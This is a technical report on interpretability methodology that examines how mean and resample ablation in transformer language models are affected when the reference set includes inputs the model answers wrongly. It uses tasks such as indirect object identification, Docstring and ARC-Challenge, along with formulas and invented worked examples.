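# Mean and resample ablation when the reference includes inputs the model gets wrong

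## What ablation measures and where its replacement values come from

Ablation tests what one part of a neural network does. The researcher runs the network on an input, replaces that part's output with a value from elsewhere, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the final output changes. The method is widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs.

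In two widely used versions of ablation, the replacement value comes from the same network's activity on other inputs. Mean ablation averages that activity over many inputs, while resample ablation copies it from one. If the network got some of those inputs wrong, part of what the researcher inserts comes from a faulty computation.

### Activations, logits and the margin

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, it maintains a vector of numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, two kinds of unit read from these vectors and add their outputs back. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP layers transform the vector at a single position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. A unit's activation is the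 vector it produces on a given input. A component is the part of the network a researcher chooses to test, which can be a head, an MLP layer, or an edge (the connection that carries one unit's output to another's input).

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

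Much of what researchers know about ablation comes from one small grammar task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", which has occurred once, and the obvious wrong answer is the subject, "John", which has occurred twice.

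To score the model on such a sentence one needs a single number, and the usual choice is the margin. Write $\ell_k(x)$ for the logit of answer $k$ on input $x$, and $y$ for the correct answer. Then

$$m(x) = \ell_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} \ell_k(x).$$

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with a fixed list of candidate answers for each task. For IOI the list holds only the two names, so the margin on the sample sentence is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive margin means the model ranks the correct name higher. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average margin of 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. On a single sentence, a margin of 3.56 means the model considers the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other name. The margin leaves out every other word the model might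 have produced, and those words receive a substantial share of the probability, since the correct name received only 49% on average.

### The effect of replacing an activation

Call the input under test $x$, and let $m(x; v)$ be the margin when the model runs on $x$ with the component's activation overwritten by the value $v$ and everything downstream recomputed. The component effect is the change this causes:

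$$E(x; v) = m(x; v) - m(x).$$

Suppose the margin on the Mary sentence is 3.5 and drops to 2.9 when one head's output is overwritten. The head's effect is then −0.6, which means the head was helping. Effects can also be positive. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied models of three to four billion parameters that learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, and found about two dozen heads whose removal nearly triples the margin. The effect can also be calculated from other measures of output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, subtract the full model's loss from the ablated model's loss, so in their work an important component gets a positive number.

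Ablation measures the net result of replacing a component's value after everything downstream has responded, not the component's own contribution to the answer. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three of the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little began to compensate. This downstream response is one reason the choice of replacement value matters so much.

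Let $a(r)$ be the component's activation on some other input $r$, and let $R$ be the reference set, the collection of inputs from which replacement values come. Mean ablation averages the activations first and then runs the model once on the test input:

$$E_{\text{mean}}(x) = m(x; \bar a_R) - m(x), \qquad \bar a_R = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} a(r).$$

Resample ablation copies the activation from a single reference input, the donor. To get a stable figure the researcher usually repeats this with many donors and averages the resulting margins:

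$$E_{\text{res}}(x) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} m(x; a(r)) - m(x).$$

If the margin were a linear function of the activation, the two formulas would give the same answer. In a transformer it generally isn't, because later layers rescale the vectors they read and pass attention scores through a softmax. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit, the 26 heads that Wang's group had proposed as the explanation of how GPT-2 small does the task. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured the share of the full model's margin that remained. That share was systematically lower with resampled values than with means. The difference was clear when they replaced whole heads, but not statistically significant when they replaced single connections.

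An average may be a vector that the component never produces on any input. Partly for this reason, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values from another input, following earlier work which held that means take the model too far from activations it could really have. However, mean ablation needs one run per test input, and its result doesn't depend on a random choice of donor input. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, is simpler still, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual average output. Li and Janson propose learning the constant that harms the model's performance least.

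The term "resample ablation" has more than one meaning. Li and Janson use it for taking replacement values from a donor input drawn from the task independently of the test input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses it for copying values from a run on a "corrupted" prompt into a run on a "clean" one. The corrupted prompt is often an altered version of the clean one, so it shares most of its words with the test input and can carry information about it that an independent donor would not.

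In any version of ablation, the replacement can have two effects, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion, the effect most people have in mind, removes the component's information about $x$, so the rest of the model has to run without it. In spoofing, the new value adds information of its own, so later layers either process $x$ as if it were some other input or receive a mixture of signals that no real input would produce.

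An experiment in the IOI paper shows how strong spoofing can be. Four heads in GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads, provide information that later heads use to avoid one of the names. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with values from sentences in which the subject and indirect object had been swapped. The average margin went from 3.55 to −3.16. Removing the heads' information alone would be expected to shrink the margin towards zero, with neither name clearly favoured. Instead, the model favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one. This can happen even when the model processes the donor sentences correctly, because the replacement values carry correct information about a different sentence.

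### Why the IOI values come from sentences with three names

Miller and colleagues give the general rule that mean and resample ablation both delete information that varies across the reference set and preserve information that is constant across it. Researchers can therefore choose what information to remove by choosing a reference set in which it varies.

Wang and colleagues decided against averaging over other IOI sentences to get replacement values for IOI. In their account, the model finds all the names so far, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The names vary across IOI sentences, so averaging removes the information about which name is which. But every IOI sentence repeats a name, so a head that signals the repetition has much the same output each time. Averaging preserves that signal, and the ablated head still supplies part of the solution.

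The second collection, the ABC prompts, uses the same sentence templates but fills them with three unrelated names, as in Miller's example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats and there is no longer a single plausible indirect object. A mean over ABC prompts still reflects that a name comes next, but it contains no information about a duplicate.

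The sentences come from 15 templates, each usable with the two names in either order. The fillers come from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of 20 places and objects. Every filler is exactly one token long, so each token position plays the same grammatical role in every sentence built from the same template. The same position might hold a verb in one template and a name in another, so Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each template. Each mean covered only about seven sentences, by the count of Miller and colleagues, who also found that the circuit's score rose steadily as they enlarged the ABC set. The size of the reference set alone can therefore change the result.

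Wang's group also used individual ABC prompts as donors. To trace which heads influence which, they paired each IOI sentence with a version containing three random names, copied one head's activation from that version into the IOI sentence's run along a chosen path through the network, and averaged the change in margin over more than 200 pairs.

A different reference set would have tested something different. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the replacement sentence contains a randomly chosen name, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the indirect object to a random name, rather than whether it produces the indirect object in the first place.

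### Three sets of inputs

An ablation study uses some inputs to find the circuit, some as test inputs to measure effects, and some to supply the replacement values. These three roles are easy to confuse, partly because the search for a circuit already needs replacement values. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, goes through the network's connections one at a time, overwrites each with its value on a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes it if the model's output barely changes. Every prompt in the search set is therefore paired with a corrupted prompt in a reference set, and the procedure doesn't use the model's answer to that corrupted prompt.

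Zhang and colleagues separate prompts by purpose more carefully than most. For IOI, they searched for circuits on 13,000 prompts, tuned their choices on another 10,000 and drew their test inputs from a further 100,000. They computed mean replacements from 128 separate ABC prompts and, for resampling, paired each prompt with an ABC prompt built on the same template. Other papers use the same prompts for more than one purpose. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), also on IOI in GPT-2 small, takes both its means and its donors from the 96 ordinary IOI prompts in its calibration set, pooled over all token positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) averages over the corrupted inputs of the task being tested.

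| Study | Where the replacement values come from | Does a reference input have a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ABC prompts from the same template | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, IOI | 128 ABC prompts for means, a paired ABC prompt for resampling | No |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | 96 IOI prompts | Yes |
| Gao and Gao | The set of task prompts under study | Yes |
| Mueller and colleagues, multiple choice | A fixed partner for each question, with changed answer symbols or order | Yes |

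Restricting one of the three sets to inputs the model gets right does not restrict the other two. For example, a researcher may test only on sentences the model completes correctly and still overwrite activations with values from sentences it gets wrong. The closest thing to a rule in these studies is Mueller and colleagues' advice that a model should generally do well on both the task and the counterfactual inputs. This is a condition on overall accuracy, so the model can still fail on individual inputs.

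The number of failed inputs in a reference set, meaning inputs on which the model's chosen answer differs from the correct one, depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues counted 884 errors on 100,000 IOI test prompts, so a reference set of 128 ordinary IOI sentences would contain about one. They also studied a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. It chose wrongly on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts, so a reference set of the same size would contain about 45 failed inputs. The activations recorded on those 45 include the ones that produced the wrong answers. If they go into the mean, or if one of them is used as the donor, it is unclear how much of the measured component effect reflects the component and how much reflects the mistakes.

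## When a reference input counts as computed wrongly

To decide whether a reference input is a failed one, a researcher needs a list of candidate answers, a correct answer for each input, and a rule for reading off the model's choice. Zhang and colleagues take the candidate with the highest logit. If $K(x)$ is the list of candidates for input $x$, the model's choice is

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_{k \in K(x)} \ell_k(x),$$

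and $x$ is a failed input if $\hat y(x) \neq y(x)$. A negative margin therefore means failure and a positive margin means success. At exactly zero a tie rule decides. For IOI it picks the candidate with the lower number in the model's vocabulary, and for multiple-choice questions it picks the option that comes first. The failure rate $q$ is the share of the reference set made up of failed inputs.

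The definition is precise, but its result depends on choices that have little to do with what happened inside the network.

### Free generation and ranked choice

Mueller and colleagues scored the same models on the same IOI test prompts in two ways. Under free generation, an answer is correct only if the indirect object is the model's most probable next token out of the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 small was right 92% of the time. Under ranked choice, an answer is correct if the model gives the indirect object a higher probability than the other name, and GPT-2 small's accuracy rounded to 100%. Zhang and colleagues also used ranked choice, but with different sentence templates and names, and counted 99,116 correct answers out of 100,000.

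So on nearly all the prompts that GPT-2 small failed under free generation, it ranked the right name above the wrong one but ranked some third word (perhaps "the") above both. The gap between the two scores is wider for some larger models. Llama-3.1 8B scored 71% under free generation and 100% under ranked choice. In a reference set of 1,000 IOI prompts for Llama, about 290 would count as failed inputs under free generation and almost none under ranked choice, even though the activations would be the same.

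Ranked choice suits ablation better when a component's effect is measured as a change in the margin, since both ignore words outside the list. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about the score they use for circuits. But with a short list, a model can be right by luck. GPT-2 small picked the right option on 23% of the four-option science questions in their benchmark, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so its activations on the questions it got right are probably no sounder than those on the questions it got wrong.

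Those science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 grade-school exam questions. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues released it in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) to test question-answering systems. One question asks how a tiger gets its stripes, and the right option is "from its parents". The harder part, ARC-Challenge, has 2,590 questions (AI2, 2018). It contains only questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one that searched a body of text and one that relied on how often words occur together.

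On ARC, the layout of the prompt also affects which inputs a model fails. Some evaluations show the model one option at a time and take the most likely one as its answer, while others list all the options in the prompt. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports that switching from the first layout to the second can improve a model's accuracy by 35%. Mueller's group lists all the options and asks for the letter of the right one. Under free generation, Gemma-2 2B got 59% of the ARC-Challenge questions right with the usual letters A to D, 62% when numbers replaced the letters, and 43% when the letters were random ones such as D, H, M and E. Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 58%, 51% and 18%. The science is the same in all three versions, so many of the extra failures must come from trouble with the labels.

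The failure rate on the test inputs can be a poor guide to the failure rate in the reference set, because the benchmark supplies the relabelled prompts as donors for ablation. Gemma fails 41% of the original questions but 57% of the random-letter versions.

### Reference prompts with no right answer

The ABC prompts have no correct answer to compare the model's choice with. In one prompt from Mueller's benchmark, Nick and John have been at a car dealership, and the sentence ends at "Bob offered a nail to". Either name could come next, and the dataset lists the correct completion as "N/A".

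The Docstring task has the same problem. A docstring is a description of a Python function written inside its code, often with one line for each argument. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the function has six arguments named with random words. The docstring has already described two of them, and the model has to name the next one. In an example from Conmy and colleagues, the right answer is "shape" and the other arguments are "files", "obj", "state", "size" and "option". Because the names carry no useful meaning, the model has to find the last-described argument in the function's first line and copy the one after it. To make reference prompts, Zhang's group randomised the names in the first line and in the docstring independently. The two lists no longer match, so there is no next argument to copy.

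One workaround is to classify each reference prompt by whether the model got its paired task prompt right, but the reference activations come from a run on different text. Mueller's ABC prompt differs from its task prompt by one word, the second mention of the subject. The ABC prompts of Zhang and colleagues share only the template with their task prompts, and can differ in all the names, the place and the object. Zhang and colleagues traced some IOI errors to the particular object word. If the model failed a task prompt for that reason, the paired reference prompt may not contain the word that caused the error.

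The other way is to invent a label. A researcher could declare that "John" is still the right answer to the nail sentence because it was right in the original. The model would then "fail" whenever it preferred Nick, which is a reasonable completion, so these failures would reflect its preference between names.

Researchers can also avoid ABC prompts altogether. Mueller's benchmark has seven other variants of each IOI sentence, some with new names and some with the roles swapped. All of them have a correct answer, and the models do as well on them as on the originals. However, they all repeat a name, so a mean over them would preserve the signal that ABC prompts are meant to remove. For IOI, most researchers have used reference sets in which failure is not well defined.

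### Output errors and component errors

Even when an input has a clear right answer, a failure shows only that the model's final choice was wrong. Ablation inserts the activation of one component, which may have worked correctly on that input. It therefore helps to distinguish an output error, where the model's final choice is wrong, from a component error, where the component's own output favours a wrong answer.

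In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on a simple coding task. They gave seven models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, unfinished lines of code such as "print(str(str(454" and checked whether each model added the right number of closing parentheses. All seven models represent one, two, three or four closing parentheses as a single token, so the task is a choice among four tokens, with a sub-task for each number of parentheses. Every model was right at least 99% of the time when the answer was one or two parentheses. When the answer was four, the four GPT-2 models were never right, Llama2-7b was right 1% of the time, and CodeLlama-7b was right 87% of the time.

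To test a single component, Rai's group used a technique known as the logit lens. Let $h_c$ be the component's output at the last position and $W_U$ the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. Then

$$\ell_c = h_c^\top W_U$$

gives the score that the component alone would assign to each token. They counted the component as correct on a prompt if the right token scored at least as high as each of the other three, and worked out its accuracy over 350 prompts for each sub-task.

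One attention head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time on all four sub-tasks, while the full model averaged 96%, so the head was right on some prompts that the model got wrong. The gap was larger in GPT-2 XL, which got none of the three-parenthesis prompts right even though one of its heads favoured the right token on at least 70% of them. If a researcher used those prompts as a failed-only reference for that head, most of the replacement values would favour the right token.

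The reverse also happens. GPT-2 small got every one-parenthesis prompt right, although only five of its 144 heads reached 70% accuracy on that sub-task. Many of the other 139 probably have nothing to do with parentheses, so they weren't necessarily faulty. Still, limiting the reference to inputs the model gets right guarantees very little about any particular head.

Rai and colleagues then tested whether the reliable heads could have produced the right answer without interference from the rest of the model. They multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, boosting ten of the 1,200 heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three- and four-parenthesis prompts. They boosted the same heads on every sub-task without reducing accuracy on the shorter answers, so the boost can't simply have pushed the model towards longer tokens. They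 explain that the model already had sound mechanisms, but faulty ones overshadowed them.

That explanation fits some failures better than others. Boosting as many as 60 heads didn't fix GPT-2 small's failures on four parentheses. Boosting 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35% but left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition, where it may have had no sound mechanism to boost. Rai's group also warns that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit.

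More importantly for ablation, the logit lens captures only what a component adds directly to the final logits. Some heads affect the answer by passing information to other heads, and their scores may be meaningless. In GPT-2 Medium, Rai and colleagues boosted ten reliable heads and got about 100% accuracy on four parentheses. When they also boosted five heads that a circuit analysis had marked as important but that act at earlier positions in the prompt, accuracy fell to 4%. Those five heads clearly affect the answer, but the test can't classify them as right or wrong.

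For IOI, it is hard to define a component error. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Movers, that lower the score of whichever name they attend to. They push against the correct answer even on sentences the model completes correctly. They are usually wrong by the logit-lens test, but Wang's group speculate that they make the model less confident when it makes a mistake. The ordinary Name Movers raise the score of the name they attend to. When Zhang and colleagues traced 137 of the model's errors, they found that in most of them earlier heads had directed the Name Movers to the wrong name. The Name Movers copied that name correctly, so their output favoured the wrong answer because of an error in the earlier heads.

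A component can also support a right and a wrong answer at the same time. For example, one MLP neuron in CodeLlama-7b raises the scores of both three and four closing parentheses. Rai's group found that most components behave like this to some extent, and that the model's answer comes from the sum of many weak, unselective contributions. A small change in that sum can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

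### Near-ties

The label "failed" doesn't measure how badly the model failed. Prompts with margins of 0.05 and −0.05 get different labels, though their activations may be almost the same. If most failures are this narrow, a failed-only reference contains a lot of computation that was nearly right.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors may cluster at small margins, but they don't report the distribution. A rough calculation for IOI supports the idea. It assumes that the margins are normally distributed around 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues measured, with 0.9% below zero. About 60% of the failures would then lie within half a logit of zero, where the model gives the wrong name at most 1.65 times the probability of the right one. The real distribution could have a longer tail of confident mistakes, so this estimate can't replace measuring the margins.

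Near-ties also make it harder to interpret a comparison between failed and correct references. Correct IOI prompts typically have large margins, while failed ones probably tend to have small ones. If the two references give different component effects, the cause could be the wrong answers or the model's lower confidence. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare failures and successes with margins of similar size, as Zhang's group did when they compared circuits.

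### Failure rates by task

Each error rate below is the published number of errors divided by the number of test prompts, except in the free-generation rows, where it is 100% minus the published accuracy.

| Task and model | Scoring rule | Failed inputs | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Choice of two names | 884 of 100,000 | 0.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Free generation | – | 8% | Mueller and colleagues |
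| Subtraction, Llama-3.1 8B | Choice of whole numbers from 0 to 99 | 56 of 1,000 | 5.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Subtraction, Llama-3.1 8B | Free generation | – | 12% | Mueller and colleagues |
| Docstring, four-layer model | Choice of 14 argument names | 3,536 of 10,000 | 35% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B | Choice of answer letters | 122 of 586 | 21% | Zhang and colleagues |
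| ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 2B | Choice of answer letters | 237 of 586 | 40% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Choice of answer letters | 271 of 586 | 46% | Zhang and colleagues |

The rest of this report uses three of these failure rates as standard cases: 0.9% for IOI, 35% for Docstring and 40% for Gemma-2 2B on ARC-Challenge. At the Gemma rate, about 52 inputs in a reference set of 128 task prompts would fail.

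Other measurements roughly agree with these figures. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports an accuracy of 60% to 65% for the Docstring model, or a failure rate of 35% to 40%. Mueller and colleagues also found a failure rate of 40% for Gemma on ARC-Challenge under ranked choice. Their figure for Qwen was 42%, four points lower than Zhang's, although both studies used the same number of test questions and apparently the same scoring rule. The reason for the gap is unclear, but a difference of a few points between two studies' failure rates shouldn't be given much weight.

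These rates are for prompts from the task itself, so they give $q$ for an unfiltered reference drawn from the task. They don't apply to the ABC prompts or the randomised docstrings, where $q$ is undefined until someone chooses how to label them.

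## How failed inputs change a mean replacement

A mean replacement is a single vector, so failed inputs in the reference set can only affect it by moving that vector. Simple algebra gives the size of the move. Split the reference set into the inputs the model got right and the inputs it got wrong, and write $\bar a_{\text{ok}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{fail}}$ for the component's average activation in each group. With failure rate $q$, the unfiltered mean is

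$$\bar a_R = (1-q)\,\bar a_{\text{ok}} + q\,\bar a_{\text{fail}}.$$

Subtracting the correct-only mean from both sides gives

$$\bar a_R - \bar a_{\text{ok}} = q\,(\bar a_{\text{fail}} - \bar a_{\text{ok}}).$$

Including the failed inputs shifts the mean by their share of the set times the difference between the component's mean activation on failed inputs and its mean on the rest. This holds for any network and any component. The shift is zero if nothing failed or if the two means are equal.

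The unfiltered mean doesn't depend on how the researcher defines failure, because it averages over all inputs. Switching from ranked choice to free generation moves inputs between the correct and failed groups, which changes $q$ and both group means, including the correct-only mean.

### The shift in logits

I'll assume for now that the margin is a linear function of the activation. (Nonlinear effects matter more for resampling, which the next section covers.) Each replacement vector then adds a fixed number of logits to the margin on a given test input. I'll call this amount the vector's push. If the pushes of the two group means differ by $D$ logits, switching from the correct-only mean to the unfiltered mean changes the component effect by $qD$.

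| Standard case | Failure rate | Change if $D$ is 1 logit | Change if $D$ is 3 logits | $D$ needed for a change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.9% | 0.009 | 0.03 | 11.3 |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 35% | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 2B | 40% | 0.40 | 1.21 | 0.25 |

For IOI, the correct and failed inputs would have to differ by more than 11 logits, about three times the model's average margin, to change an effect by a tenth of a logit. For most components, the failed inputs therefore have a negligible effect on the result. On ARC-Challenge, a difference of a quarter of a logit is enough to cause the same change.

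Very small reference sets are an exception. Suppose a researcher averaged over seven ordinary IOI sentences per template, about as many as the original study used for its ABC means. At a failure rate of 0.9%, each template has a 6% chance of including a failed input, and one failure in seven makes $q$ 14% for that template. Over 15 templates, there is about a 60% chance that at least one mean is affected.

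Some evidence suggests that the group means differ. *No Answer Needed* (2025) calculates almost exactly the quantity in the formula, for a different purpose. It subtracts the mean activation on questions a model gets wrong from the mean on questions it gets right, and uses the result as a "correctness direction" to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) constructs such directions at every attention head and MLP output, and reports that linear classifiers can extract a good deal of information about eventual success from a model's activations. But it also warns that a direction that predicts success may not be a good one for steering the model. The two group means could therefore be far apart as vectors and still have nearly the same effect on the margin.

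### A constructed example with two heads

In this invented example, the model gets the test input right. Head A contributes +2 to the margin on every input the model gets right and −1 on every input it gets wrong. Head B contributes 1.5 on the test input and averages 0.5 in both groups.

Under the unfiltered mean, head A's contribution becomes $2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$, so the margin falls by $3q$. Under the correct-only mean, its contribution stays at 2 and the margin doesn't change. Head B's contribution goes from 1.5 to 0.5 under either mean, so the margin always falls by 1. (As component effects these falls have a minus sign: $-3q$ and $-1$.)

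| Reference mean | Fall from ablating A | Fall from ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-only | 0 | 1 |
| Unfiltered, IOI failure rate | 0.03 | 1 |
| Unfiltered, $q = 1/3$ | 1 | 1 |
| Unfiltered, Docstring failure rate | 1.06 | 1 |
| Unfiltered, Gemma ARC-Challenge failure rate | 1.21 | 1 |

Head B looks more important when $q$ is below $1/3$, and head A does when $q$ is above it. The Docstring rate is so close to $1/3$ that chance in drawing the reference prompts could put either head first.

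Under the correct-only mean, head A appears to do nothing, although it adds more to the margin than head B on this input. A's output is the same on all the successes, so a mean over only those inputs preserves it, just as a mean over IOI sentences would preserve the signal that a name repeats. A correct-only mean can therefore hide a component that helps on every success, most likely when that component is part of the reason the model succeeds.

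The choice of mean also affects the scores of whole circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside a circuit with its mean over a dataset, and the definition places no condition on whether the model answered those inputs correctly. Its faithfulness score is the circuit's margin minus the margin with everything ablated, divided by the full model's margin minus that same baseline. Suppose A and B are the only two heads, so the full margin is 3.5. With both ablated it is $2.5 - 3q$, and a circuit containing only B has a margin of $3.5 - 3q$. Its faithfulness is then

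$$\frac{1}{1 + 3q},$$

which is 100% under the correct-only mean and 45% at Gemma's failure rate. The circuit and the test input are the same in both cases.

We can't conclude that the unfiltered mean gives the true importance of head A, because the size of the fall in the margin can't distinguish a head that helps on the test input from one that does nothing. A third invented head, C, contributes nothing on successes and −3 on failures. Its unfiltered mean is $-3q$, so ablating it on a success also lowers the margin by $3q$. The whole fall comes from inserting a harmful value that the head produces only when the model fails.

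Real models seem to contain something like head C. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) studies reasoning problems with more steps than usual. It describes one set of heads that drives correct predictions and another that drives wrong ones and suppresses the first. When knocking out the second set corrected the model's answers, 14 of the 15 heads most responsible for the corrected answers were the same ones that produce its ordinary correct answers. This fits Rai and colleagues' finding that sound mechanisms can be present on failed inputs but outweighed.

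The closest measurements of the size of this difference come from mathematics. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They measured each MLP layer's direct contribution to the difference between the two signs' logits at the point where the model writes the sign. On determinant problems where Gemma-3-27B wrote a plus, layer 58 favoured plus by an average of 2.30 logits when plus was right, and favoured minus by 0.98 when plus was wrong. The two group means are 3.3 logits apart, slightly more than those of head A. The layers listed for the other four models had differences between 0.3 and 1.1 logits.

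A reference set of such problems with 40% failures would shift Gemma's mean by 1.3 logits. The natural failure rate is much lower. A bank of 4,050 determinants yielded 218 sign errors from Gemma, and a 5% share of failures would shift the mean by less than 0.2 logits.

On the failed problems, the right sign was minus, and layer 58 pushed towards minus while the model wrote plus, so the layer also wasn't making the mistake. Much of the difference between the groups may reflect their different right answers. Whether a mean retains information about the right answer depends on the mix of answers in the reference set.

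### What averages out and what survives

Head A's numbers apply only if a push towards the right answer on one input also pushes towards the right answer on another, which is often not the case. A head that copies "Mary" to the output helps on a sentence whose answer is Mary but has no effect on the margin between Tom and Anna. IOI sentences draw on about 100 names, so a mean over many of them contains a little support for each name and almost none for one of the test sentence's names over the other. The same is true of failed sentences if their wrong answers are spread over many names.

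Averaging keeps only the content that applies whatever the names are. The errors that Zhang and colleagues traced suggest that failed inputs share a weak signal for avoiding the repeated name. If so, their mean will contain that weak signal and will affect any IOI sentence that receives it.

The sign errors are a simpler case because there are only two possible answers. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish "amplifier" layers, which support whichever sign the model is writing, from "stamp" layers, which push towards a fixed sign whatever the model is writing. Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B is an amplifier. If an amplifier pushes equally hard in both directions, its pushes cancel over equal numbers of plus and minus cases. Layer 75 of Qwen-2.5-72B is a stamp that pushes towards minus even on problems where the model correctly writes plus, so balancing the cases does not cancel its push.

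A mean over only correct answers would also keep layer 75's push towards minus. When Qwen wrote a plus in a determinant, that push was 1.02 logits if the plus was right and 0.72 if it was wrong. Qwen's successes and failures differ mainly in layer 77, which opposes the push. Agarwal and colleagues call it a rescue layer and say that the model errs when nothing opposes its default towards minus. Layer 77 therefore has a role like head A's, and a mean over correct plus answers would tend to preserve its corrective effect.

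Failures can also unbalance a mean in which the two signs would otherwise cancel. Across the five models and two tasks in the study, the models made 1,037 errors by writing minus and 491 by writing plus. If an amplifier layer always added 3 logits to the sign the model writes, its mean output over failures in those proportions would favour minus by about 1.1 logits, even though the layer treats both signs alike.

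Multiple-choice letters work the same way. Suppose a component adds 4 logits to whichever letter the model is about to choose. Its mean gives each letter 4 logits times the share of reference questions on which the model chose that letter. If the model chose all four equally often, each letter gets 1 logit and the margin is unaffected. Now suppose the model gets 40% of the questions wrong, its correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, and its wrong answers are 55% A and 15% each for B, C and D. The model then chose A 37% of the time and each of the others 21%, so the unfiltered mean favours A by 0.64 logits, while the correct-only mean favours no letter. The unfiltered mean therefore raises the margin on test questions where A is right and lowers it where A is the strongest rival.

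Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured how answers lean in practice, using 41 models (Gemma-2 2B among them) and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once at every letter. If a model sticks with the same option throughout, right or wrong, its answers fall once on each letter. Only questions where the chosen option changes can make the overall distribution uneven. With $F$ as the share of such questions, $g$ as the distribution of their answers over the letters and $u$ as an even distribution, the overall distribution $f$ satisfies

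$$f - u = F\,(g - u).$$

The same mixture formula applies here, with order-dependent questions in place of failed inputs. On four-option benchmarks, the answers that changed with option order leaned strongly towards the letters each model favoured overall, with a median similarity of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers shuffled the letters in the estimated preference, the similarity fell to −0.10.

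For ablation, this suggests that rotating the options in a reference set would cancel most of the content tied to particular answers but not the letter preference. A correct-only reference also contains the preference, because a model that favours A gets more questions right when A is the correct letter. On benchmarks with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that moving every correct option to the best letter rather than the worst raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on average. These are measurements of final answers, so they can't show how much of the preference passes through any one component.

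The preferred letter varies between models. In *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, the base version of Gemma-4-E2B mostly picked A without worked examples in the prompt, while Claire-7B mostly picked D. To match the true distribution of letters, 38.3% of Gemma's answers would have had to change. Adding worked examples cut that to 11.2%. The same questions can therefore give a mean with a strong or weak letter bias, depending on the prompt.

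A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that letter preferences also matter in ablated models. They replaced everything outside a small circuit for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge with values from prompts with numbered options, then added a fitted constant to the score of each answer letter. On 169 held-out questions, the circuit's agreement with the model's wrong answers rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and with its correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%. The values from the numbered prompts probably contained little of the model's preference among letters, but correcting the output can't show where in the network that preference came from.

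A bias may also be tied to one word. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a copying head in GPT-2 that responds too strongly to "brown" in questions about the colours of objects, and attributes a large share of the model's errors to it. Failed inputs would often contain "brown", so the head's average output over them would promote that word. This would change the margin only on test questions where "brown" is a possible answer.

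### Lost information and added harm

Ablation can lower the margin by removing information (deletion), by adding something harmful (spoofing), or by both. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists both among the standard objections to mean ablation from earlier work, but uses means anyway because a stricter alternative proved much harder to satisfy.

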